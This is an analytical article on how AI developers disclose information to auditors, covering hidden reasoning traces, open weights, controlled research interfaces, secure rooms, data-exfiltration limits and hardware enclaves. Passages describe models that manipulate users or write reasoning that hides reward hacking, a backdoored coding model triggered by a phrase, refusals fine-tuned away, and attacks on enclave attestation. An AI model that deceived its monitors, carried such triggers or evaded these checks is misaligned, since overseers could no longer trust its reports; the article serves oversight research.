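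Software flaws usually meet those conditions, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Defence is harder in other fields. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings around the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles the problem with the locks. In one case, criminals used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Detectors may not solve the problem either. In tests of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, its detector worked less well on articles that had already got past it. If a detector is public, forgers can use it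 to check and improve their work.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

The Brown students' version of GPT-2 seems to weaken the case for secrecy, since attackers who can build a model themselves gain little from its release. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many would-be attackers are less capable. In their view, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. Code is especially useful to people with limited skills, and weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

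They acknowledge that their argument covers only the effects on intentional misuse, leaving out economic benefits, scientific progress and the need to hold AI companies to account, and that it mostly concerns what people could do with a new capability. A fault in a developer's own safeguard is different because the company can often fix it centrally, as a website owner can fix a flaw in their site. Their reasoning therefore supports withholding some models more strongly than it supports keeping researchers from examining the safeguards.

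### Hidden reasoning

The reasoning a model writes out before answering is perhaps the hardest thing to classify as secret or public, because it shows auditors how the model may have reached its answer but can also be used by competitors to train their own models.

When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating a user, but training the text to be polite or to comply with policy could also remove those signs. OpenAI therefore left out this training, and it did not want to show users the reasoning without it. It acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages.

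According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), Google's Gemini also provides only summaries of its reasoning, and many commercial systems no longer show the raw text.

The concern about copying has some basis. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make copying a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

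*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later paper by Swire, treats the security and competitive motives for secrecy separately, according to the Cybersecurity Wiki. The distinction is useful because a developer can describe a commercial interest as a security need. Losing a technique to a rival may hurt the developer without making its customers less safe.

Outsiders lose important evidence when a model's reasoning is hidden. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring that reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final answers. Customers also lose the ability to see how the model handled a complicated prompt, which is why Willison, a software developer, calls the decision to hide the reasoning "a big step backwards" in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

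Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, propose showing an edited version of the model's reasoning. Their method reorders the intermediate conclusions and removes passages of self-talk. They report that people can still follow the edited reasoning, while models trained on it learn less from it. This may suit a customer who wants to check a calculation, but it is riskier for an auditor looking for deception, because the method might remove a remark such as "the tests only check the last line".

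An auditor under contract could read the original text while the public sees a summary or an edited version. The auditor could then check whether the public version is faithful, and the developer would not have to hand millions of training examples to its competitors. OpenAI has already brought in outside reviewers for a related problem. The automated graders in some of its training runs could see the models' reasoning, which might have taught the models to write reasoning that scored well instead of revealing what they were doing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's own analysis.

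Private access would not help independent researchers without a contract, who would still see only what the public sees. A customer who got a strange answer would still have no direct way to investigate it. The raw text is also imperfect evidence, since OpenAI's case for monitoring it depends on the assumption that it is readable and accurately reflects how the model works.

### The dispute over open weights

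Advocates of open weights can point out that most deep outside scrutiny of language models already depends on open models. Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison of auditing tools and Goyal and colleagues' work on lie detection both used them. Open weights let any competent researcher run white-box tests, including researchers a developer would never choose as auditors. *What Is Reasoning* notes that open-weight models also show their reasoning text.

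Publication can also protect customers. A customer who runs a model on its own computers can keep its data there, check that its copy matches the published file and go on using the model if the developer withdraws it. Nobody can replace the model without getting into the customer's own systems. Swire also argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society.

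Opponents reply that publishing weights is permanent. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, restrict access or switch the model off. None of these measures would affect downloaded copies. Attackers can also fine-tune away a published model's refusals and use it to develop attacks on closed models. Anthropic warns that if companies release distilled models openly, dangerous capabilities will spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but that does not make the point about control wrong.

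Supporters of release can answer that one more model adds little danger if similar models are already available. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a broader form of this argument, in which a researcher publishes because someone else soon will. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise everyone could justify publishing by saying that others were about to. The argument is stronger when a comparable model has already been released, because attackers then have most of what they need.

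The case for publication is therefore good for models that offer attackers little they cannot already get, and much weaker for the first model with a seriously dangerous ability. A developer can delay publication but cannot reverse it. The drawback of waiting is that, until the model is published, only people the developer has chosen can examine it in depth.

### What to disclose, item by item

For most other kinds of information, developers can publish one part and show the rest to an auditor. Anthropic did something similar with its report on distillation. It published the size of the campaigns and a general description of the methods, but shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Those groups could use the indicators to block the accounts, but publishing them might have helped the people behind the accounts avoid detection.

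Hall and colleagues warn that publishing the measures a system optimises can make them easier to game. Publishing test questions carries the same risk, so an auditor may keep some of them secret, even from the developer.

In the table below, "suffice" means that an auditor who reports its conclusions publicly could do the job that full publication would otherwise do.

| Item | Who gains from publication | Can the developer undo it? | Would disclosure to an auditor alone suffice? |
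|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Researchers, customers who want their own copy, competitors, and attackers who cannot afford to train a model | No. Copies keep working, and the developer cannot force their owners to update them | Usually, for checking the developer's claims. Not for research by many independent teams or for customers who want to run the model themselves |
| Architecture | Researchers and competitors. A thief with stolen weights gains a little | No, but the information loses value as methods change | Usually |
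| Safeguard design | Researchers who look for faults, developers who want to copy good ideas, and attackers | No, but the developer can change the safeguard on a model it hosts | For exact thresholds and unfixed faults, yes. The general design benefits from wider review |
| Test results | Customers, regulators and researchers. Attackers gain if the results include methods that work | No, but the auditor can write new test questions | For working attack methods and unused questions, yes. Customers need the main findings |
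| Security measures | Customers and other companies that want to improve their defences. Attackers gain from exact details | No, but the developer can change passwords and settings | For the details, yes, if the auditor publishes its conclusion and what it checked |
| Incident reports | People affected, customers and other developers. Attackers gain if the fault is still there | No, but the danger falls once the developer has fixed the fault | No. People affected need to know, although technical details can wait for a fix |

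## Controlled access through interfaces and secure rooms

An auditor can examine something sensitive without getting a copy of it. Under structured access, an idea Shevlane set out in 2022, outsiders perform a fixed set of operations on a model that stays on the developer's machines. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes his definition, which requires the arrangement to stop people from using the system harmfully and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it.

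An ordinary chatbot that runs on its developer's servers roughly fits this description, but it gives researchers very little access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. None of the alignment papers they reviewed had studied a model through a developer's interface, and some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a "research API", a separate interface that would let researchers' programs do more than customers' programs can. It would show logits, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, offer related models of different sizes for comparison, and clearly identify which model was answering. They left activations and gradients off the list of core features because the methods that use them were still immature in 2023.

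Progress since then has been slow. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that interfaces could by then support some white-box methods too, but evaluators were still mostly limited to black-box access at the time.

Bucknall and Trager want each researcher to get only the access their project needs. That is sensible for research with a fixed question, but it suits audits less well, because auditors are often looking for faults that nobody has described yet and may not know what they need until they have started. An audit agreement should therefore include a quick way to ask for more access.

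### One audit from start to finish

An auditor might suspect that a coding model inserts a security vulnerability whenever a request contains a certain phrase. No developer has published a complete procedure for this kind of audit, but the existing proposals can be combined into one.

The developer first checks who the auditors are and how well they protect their own computers. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, supports vetting researchers before they can reach certain parts of an AI system. Hurel and colleagues would also screen the auditor's staff and require a security assessment of the auditor before access begins.

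The two sides then agree on the scope. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI), Tlaie and Farrell (2025) borrow the "terms of engagement" that financial auditors use, which list the services included, the activities excluded and each side's responsibilities. Tlaie and Farrell also want confidentiality clauses with clear penalties and time limits, provided these don't weaken protections for whistleblowers. In this audit, the agreement might cover activations, gradients and fine-tuning for one version of the model, and exclude the developer's training code. It has to name the version because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a model may change so much during a 20-day audit that customers get something different from what the auditors tested.

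When the work starts, the developer issues temporary accounts that expire on an agreed date. Each account gives access only to what its holder needs, so a person reading test reports may be unable to see gradients. A liaison on the developer's staff answers questions and fixes technical problems.

The developer's servers record who connected and what they did. Tlaie and Farrell suggest storing these logs on a blockchain, so that nobody can alter them without being detected. A simpler method would probably be enough, since there are only two parties. The developer could send the auditor a signed copy of the log every evening.

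Before results reach the auditor's own computers, they wait in a holding area while someone on the developer's security team checks them for weights, personal data and working methods of attack. This lets the developer hold back embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. The contract should therefore list the permitted reasons for withholding a result, set a deadline for each decision, and let the auditor say publicly that the developer has withheld something. Hurel and colleagues would require the auditor to report any dangerous ability to the developer within a set number of hours of discovering it.

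When access ends, the accounts expire, the developer deletes the fine-tuned copies, and both sides work through a checklist of keys, transcripts and forgotten accounts. This last step is easy to neglect. Hurel and colleagues cite a press report about an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. The report contained no evidence that anyone had misused the folder.

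### Running the analysis where the weights are

An auditor using a research interface sends analysis code to the model and gets back the results. The auditor can first write and test the code on a stand-in. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, in which auditors write their code using mock parts of the AI system and mock data. The developer then runs the finished code on the real system.

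For the suspect coding model, the auditor might submit 2,000 requests, half of which have led to flawed code. The server runs them and records the activations at the last position in one layer. If that layer has 4,096 activations per position, the server records about 8.2 million numbers. It trains a probe on some of the requests, tests it on the others, and returns an accuracy figure and a score for each request. The auditor learns whether the activations distinguish requests that led to flawed code from those that led to sound code, and receives about 2,000 numbers instead of 8.2 million.

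The server can handle gradients in a similar way, using them to rank possible replacements for each token in a request and returning only the 50 most promising. The auditor can continue searching for the trigger phrase without seeing the gradients, which can reveal a simple model's weights. The rankings still reveal some information about the model, so a developer might limit how many searches the auditor can run.

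To fine-tune the model, the auditor uploads examples and chooses the training settings. The server trains a separate copy of the model, which the auditor can query but not download. Customers never use this copy.

Useful interfaces let auditors run their own code, and a malicious program could hide some of the model's weights in the digits of its results. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the results small. A list of 2,000 four-byte scores holds 8,000 bytes, so a thief would need 125 million runs to copy a one-terabyte model. The developer can also allow only approved operations, which rules out new methods, or inspect the code before running it, which takes time and shows the developer how the auditor works.

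The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 disagreed about whether such an interface could support interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. One thought researchers would need "full code access to the model", at least for now. Another said they understood some internal structures well enough to test for them without seeing the numbers. A third warned that any such interface would reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and size of the model's components. That warning probably still holds, but the auditing experiments since then have used activations and gradients in fairly standard ways that an interface could support.

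### Services that already exist

The best working examples of controlled access are for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, runs large open models on shared machines. Researchers use a software library called NNsight to read and change a model's activations while it runs there. Tlaie and Farrell cite NDIF, NNsight and OpenMined as evidence that the technology for deeper audits is available.

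NDIF shows that many researchers can study a large model's internals without each having the hardware to run it. It is weaker evidence that this kind of access can keep a model's weights secret. Anyone can download the weights of the open models NDIF hosts, so it has little reason to stop users from copying them, and nobody has much reason to try. A developer with a closed model would have to add defences against copying and test them against people who want to get past them.

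The services available for closed models are narrower. Developers and cloud companies sell fine-tuning; Charnock and colleagues cite GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Customers upload training examples and can then use the altered model, but they don't get its weights, activations or gradients. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but Hurel and colleagues note that it does not cover other kinds of testing.

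According to a comment on the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, the evaluation group METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it pre-release access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Another commenter said that Apollo Research had no such access to Anthropic's Fable, whose filters restrict work on AI research and development. Even access without these filters is black-box access.

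Developers may build better interfaces for their own protection. One commenter on the post predicts that AI companies will rely less on trusting their employees and will want systems that stay safe even if an attacker takes over an employee's account. If that prediction is right, an interface that lets staff fine-tune a model without touching its weights would already exist, and opening it to a few auditors would cost relatively little.

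### Limiting how much data can leave

Tlaie and Farrell recommend isolating the network that an auditor uses and limiting its bandwidth, so that a thief who got in would find it hard to take much out. They give no figures, but the arithmetic is simple:

days needed = size of the data ÷ amount allowed out per day

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If only 1 GB can leave each day, a full copy takes 1,000 days. A thief who could compress the weights tenfold would need 100 days, though compression that severe would probably damage the model. An audit of 20 business days lasts about 28 calendar days, enough time to remove 2.8% of the file, or 28% with compression. The limit is therefore much more effective if the auditor's accounts expire automatically when the audit ends.

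Other kinds of data are much smaller. The table below assumes two bytes per activation or logit and four bytes of text per token. The activations are for a model the size of Gaperon.

| Data leaving the developer's network | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| The same weights, compressed tenfold | 100 GB | 100 days |
| Activations from every layer for one 1,000-token prompt | 262 MB | About 6 hours |
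| 2,050 full lists of 100,000 logits | 410 MB | About 10 hours |
| A million answers of 1,000 tokens each | 4 GB | 4 days |

Under the limit, an auditor who downloaded full activations could examine fewer than four prompts a day, which is another reason to do the analysis on the developer's side. The logits in the table would be enough to work out the last layer of a model with a hidden size of 2,048, using the method of Carlini and colleagues, and the limit would delay that attack by less than a day.

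**The limit does not prevent distillation either, because distilling a model requires its answers, and text takes up very little space.** The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens each, these would come to about 128 GB. Extracting them would take 128 days at 1 GB a day, or 32 days if the text were compressed to a quarter of its size. A competitor could extract a smaller but still useful set of answers within a week.

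To restrict distillation, a developer has to limit the number and length of answers and watch for questions that look like a training set. Hurel and colleagues also suggest a contract clause that forbids auditors from collecting data for distillation. An audit may need tens of thousands of answers, so a cap could stop a distillation campaign that needs millions without hindering the audit.

The limit also works only on a network that customers do not share. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 TB of text, four times the size of the weights in the example. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would be too loose to protect the weights. The developer has to apply the limit to the audit as a whole, since ten accounts with 1 GB a day each could copy out the full file in 100 days.

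### Secure rooms

Some of what an auditor needs is on paper or in people's heads. Internal test reports, records of how the developer filtered its data, and rules on staff access are short enough to copy quickly, so a data limit does little to protect them. Charnock and colleagues point to methods that other industries use routinely, including document review rooms on the company's premises, escorts, staff screening, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks.

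In a secure room, the auditor's staff might leave their phones at the door and read the documents on a developer-owned computer with no internet connection. They would write their notes on the same machine, and the developer would check the notes before letting them out of the room, though the staff could still remember what they had read. The room could also hold a terminal connected to the model, with more access than the developer is willing to offer over the internet.

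Secure rooms take up staff time. Escorting a visitor for 20 eight-hour days takes 160 hours, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may have few people with the experience to run these safeguards. It takes less staff time for the developer to answer yes or no to specific questions. OpenAI did something similar for METR when it confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. But METR had to trust OpenAI's answer, which is a poor substitute for reading the results.

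Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the most secure format because the developer keeps full control of access. But in March 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible", mainly for political reasons. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. These are good objections to compulsory international inspections, but they apply much less when a company invites an auditor into its offices. Tlaie and Farrell themselves recommend voluntary visits in the meantime, and in 2026 developers announced their own on-site programmes.

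Tlaie and Farrell expected most audits to be remote, so they mapped the threats to remote audits by how much capability and deliberate intent each requires. An access key accidentally posted online ranks lowest on both, and espionage by a well-funded state ranks highest on both. A disgruntled contractor needs little capability but strong intent. A secure room protects well against a leaked key, which would not work from outside the room, but less well against the contractor, who may have permission to be inside.

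### The Huawei precedent

Britain ran an arrangement like this for telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's products for use in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the staff held British security clearance and could inspect Huawei's source code. From 2014, a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the work and published annual reports.

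In its 2019 report, the board described serious faults the centre had found in Huawei's software engineering, which made the company's products more vulnerable. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so a flaw in the library would be hard to fix in every copy. British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board also reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before.

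But the centre could not establish that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Other software converts source code into the form that a machine runs, and Huawei's process for doing this was too inconsistent for the centre to repeat it reliably and compare the results. The board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. In July 2020, after new US sanctions affected Huawei's supply of chips, the British government ordered operators to remove its equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

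The centre is a good precedent for letting outsiders examine a company's most sensitive material under controlled conditions. It also shows that deep access can leave basic questions unanswered. An auditor who has all of an AI model's weights still has to check whether that model is the one customers are using, and a finding is of limited use if nobody can make the developer act on it.

### Who is responsible for each control

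Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the dangers in their Access–Risk Matrix. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. The developer and auditor share responsibility for the others, except for the one marked in the table.

| Danger | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls (shared) | Contractual controls (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
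| Theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves, environments that block exports | Access only for the agreed evaluation, logged sessions, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, duty to destroy data |
| Reconstruction | Compartmentalised systems, differential privacy, interfaces built for one task | Approval based on need to know, review of query patterns (**developer alone**) | Non-compete clauses, ban on collecting data for distillation |
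| Bypass | Isolated fine-tuning, restricted access to parts of the training system | Coordinated disclosure, limited time for attacks on the safeguards | Agreements on responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or the scope of the work | Vetting, coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
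| Exposure | Secure enclaves, tools that detect data leaks, secure places to handle data | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents, joint security standards |
| Credentials | Several proofs of identity at login, hardware keys, minimum permissions | Security training, monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches, security assessment before access |
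| Persistence | Automatic expiry of accounts | Regular checks of who has access, checklists for ending it | End dates, termination procedures, identification of dormant accounts |

Most of these are ordinary security practices. Companies already know how to make an account expire, for example, and can start doing it for auditors without waiting for research.

The main gap is manipulation, which has no row of its own even though Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest kind. Isolated fine-tuning covers part of the problem. A developer should also make sure that no auditor's account can deploy a model, and check after each audit that the weights customers use have not changed.

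Shared responsibility can also be too vague. Only the auditor can control how it stores transcripts on its own computers, and only the developer can close an account on its own servers. If a contract makes both responsible for ending access, each may assume the other has done it. Making one named person responsible for each item would avoid this.

### What auditors give up

A developer that logs an auditor's queries to protect itself can also see the auditor's questions, and could train the model to do well on them. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the logs only to security staff who don't work on training, and by agreeing in the contract not to train on the questions.

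The auditor can also check by choosing 200 of its 1,000 questions at random, keeping them secret, and asking them only after the model's release. If the released model passed 95% of the questions that the developer had seen but only 80% of the secret ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This works for behaviour that the auditor can test through the public product, but not for analyses that need the model's internals.

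A developer can also connect the auditor to a different model, by mistake or on purpose. Bucknall and Trager ask developers to label versions clearly and keep them stable, as does Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). Labels prevent honest mistakes but not deception. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint confirms which file the developer submitted, but the server could still load another one, much as Huawei's source code could differ from the software in its equipment. Proving which model produced an answer takes special hardware or cryptography.

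Security requirements also favour large auditors. If the necessary protection costs $200,000 a year, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each audit for a firm that does 20 a year, and $100,000 for a firm that does two. Clearance rules may exclude foreign researchers. Bucknall and Trager would give deeper access to the people a developer trusts most, but they acknowledge that someone has to decide who belongs in each tier and what counts as research.

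At present, the developer usually controls access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event at the institute, describes access as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. An auditor that relies on a developer's goodwill may be reluctant to complain. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, some people defended evaluators who keep quiet about special access, because publicity could attract hackers and lead other groups to pester the developer for the same terms. Another commenter replied that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. The case for silence seems weak for basic facts such as whether an auditor tested a model with its filters on or off, since nobody can interpret the results without knowing that.

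An independent body could take some of these decisions away from developers. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, separate from the developer's own research, to review each access request. They also suggest an outside organisation to mediate between developers and researchers, and Mozilla urges policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme. Such an organisation could run a secure facility that small auditors rent for a few weeks instead of building their own. It would need strong protection because it would have access to several developers' models. Bucknall and Trager also warn that such an organisation could break competition law, make it too expensive for newcomers to enter AI research, or concentrate more power in the leading companies.

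## Hardware enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Keeping a model on its developer's machines protects the weights, but the auditor then has to send its test questions there, and the developer may train on them, even by accident. A government agency's questions may also be dangerous themselves.

In the Google DeepMind announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a choice between the evaluators handing over their questions and the developer handing over its weights. In practice, the evaluators shared their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the technical report on the same project by Andrew Trask and his co-authors, who knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that the evaluator could protect a benchmark.

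Contracts can forbid a developer from storing the auditor's questions or training on them, but the auditor cannot easily check that the developer complied. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs replace some of the auditor's trust in the developer with trust in hardware or mathematics.

### How an enclave works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area inside a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Early enclaves had too little memory for machine learning. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

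A remote user can check an enclave through attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware takes cryptographic fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with a secret key. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expected.

This reduces what the user has to trust, but does not eliminate it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, lists AMD, its firmware, standard cryptography, and whoever houses the machine, who must not physically attack it. The guide also notes that attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct.

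### Attestable Audits, step by step

In June 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a complete procedure for testing a model this way:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image. It creates a public key for encrypting files and a private key for decrypting them, and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
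3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its code and questions, and both send them to the enclave, which alone can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a further isolated area that stops malicious code in either upload from interfering with the rest.
5. The test code produces one overall result. The enclave publishes it in a public log with a signed statement containing the fingerprints of the model and the audit, then shuts down.
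6. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

The last step is meant to prevent somebody from swapping the model after the audit, but it works only if the developer serves customers from enclaves too.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature in step 5 ties the result to the two fingerprints, but their pseudocode signs only the fingerprints. A real system would also have to sign the result, or somebody could attach a better score to a genuine signature.

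The design has six security goals:

- **Model verifiability:** the attestation identifies the exact weights and model code.
- **Audit verifiability:** the result belongs to an approved version of the test.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the test material stay secret.
- **Transparency:** anyone can inspect the enclave's software image and look up the fingerprints.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one session remains for the next.
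- **Output verifiability:** a customer can confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

The design's threat model covers attackers on the network who intercept, alter or forge messages, but not those who only block the service. It also covers attackers who control the host machine or have physical access to it, and who might copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or infer secrets from side channels. The design does not stop customers from extracting information about the model by querying it.

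### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They tested it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language, and repeated the tests without an enclave.

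| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics chip (GPU), uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost over GPU inference came from using ordinary processors instead of the GPUs a developer would use. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure matches the four-core machine without an enclave. In their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

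The time still matters more than the money. An audit with 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would cost about $116 in this enclave and take 12.6 days, compared with under three hours on the GPU.

Compression is a bigger problem for the audit. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and offer customers the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from the full one. The attestation does not show that the two behave alike. The compressed models scored several points lower on general knowledge than the full one, partly because of compression, and a compressed model might fail a dangerous task that the full model could do. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to remove the need for compression in models that fit on one GPU, and to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

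### From stand-ins to a commercial model

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, on a small pilot of a GPU enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. GPT-2 stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support protected computing.

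A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and data, and staff at both organisations then read and approved it. With everybody on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should concentrate on how organisations reach agreement.

In the August 2026 pilot, which used real secrets, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserve questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that its PySyft software managed the submission, approval and running of each side's code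 on Google's cloud.

An enclave normally protects one user from the company that owns the machine, but in this case two users of the same machine also needed protection from each other. MINT Research illustrates this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. They can agree on a short program that compares the two figures and outputs only which millionaire is richer, then run it in an enclave.

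A developer may not want an evaluator to read the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. Under the pilot's design, each side can black out parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can approve code it cannot read because that code has no way to send the questions out.

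The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rebuilding Flash-Lite from public components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code remained that nobody could inspect or restrict in the planned way. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the model, housed the machine, and used its own services to sign and verify the attestation. Outsiders cannot exactly reproduce the builds of the operating system that ran in the enclave. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would therefore still have had to trust it, although Google would have had to subvert its own security product to read the questions, which is much harder than reading an ordinary log.

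AVERI graded its own run and sent Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe Gemini is.

### Protected computing on AI chips in 2026

Trask and his co-authors say a GPU enclave slows computing by under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements of the H100. They found that legal agreements and code review cost more than computing. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined to run secure evaluations with PySyft and intends to use this work in developing voluntary standards.

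Model size is still the main technical obstacle. The Gemini pilot ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. At one byte per weight, that chip can hold at most 80 billion weights, with no room left for the calculations. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 of these chips, which would have to exchange data constantly without exposing it. The pilot team's next milestone is to use encrypted clusters of H100s and newer B200s. Trask and colleagues had warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model.

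### Attacks on enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access. Later research showed why manufacturers do not promise this.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that the attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An earlier attack of this kind had cost about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering.

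Chuang and colleagues exploited a weakness in current server enclaves, which always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats without being able to read it, and enough repetitions can reveal a secret. On a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers obtained a key that let them sign attestations for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting one from another computer.

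| Attack | What it required | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system, equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel's attestation and, through it, Nvidia's; the secrecy of signing keys inside an AMD enclave |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to insert a device beside the memory | The secrecy of data inside the enclave |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, 2026 | Software alone | The secrecy of the seed behind the chip's attestation key |

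*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both 2025 attacks to the same repetitive encryption, which only a change to the hardware can fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack on Milan, which shows that physical security is not always enough to protect an enclave.

A forged attestation may harm an audit more than a leak would. Leaked test questions ruin one benchmark, which the auditor can replace. A developer that could forge attestations could publish a properly signed score for a test that never took place.

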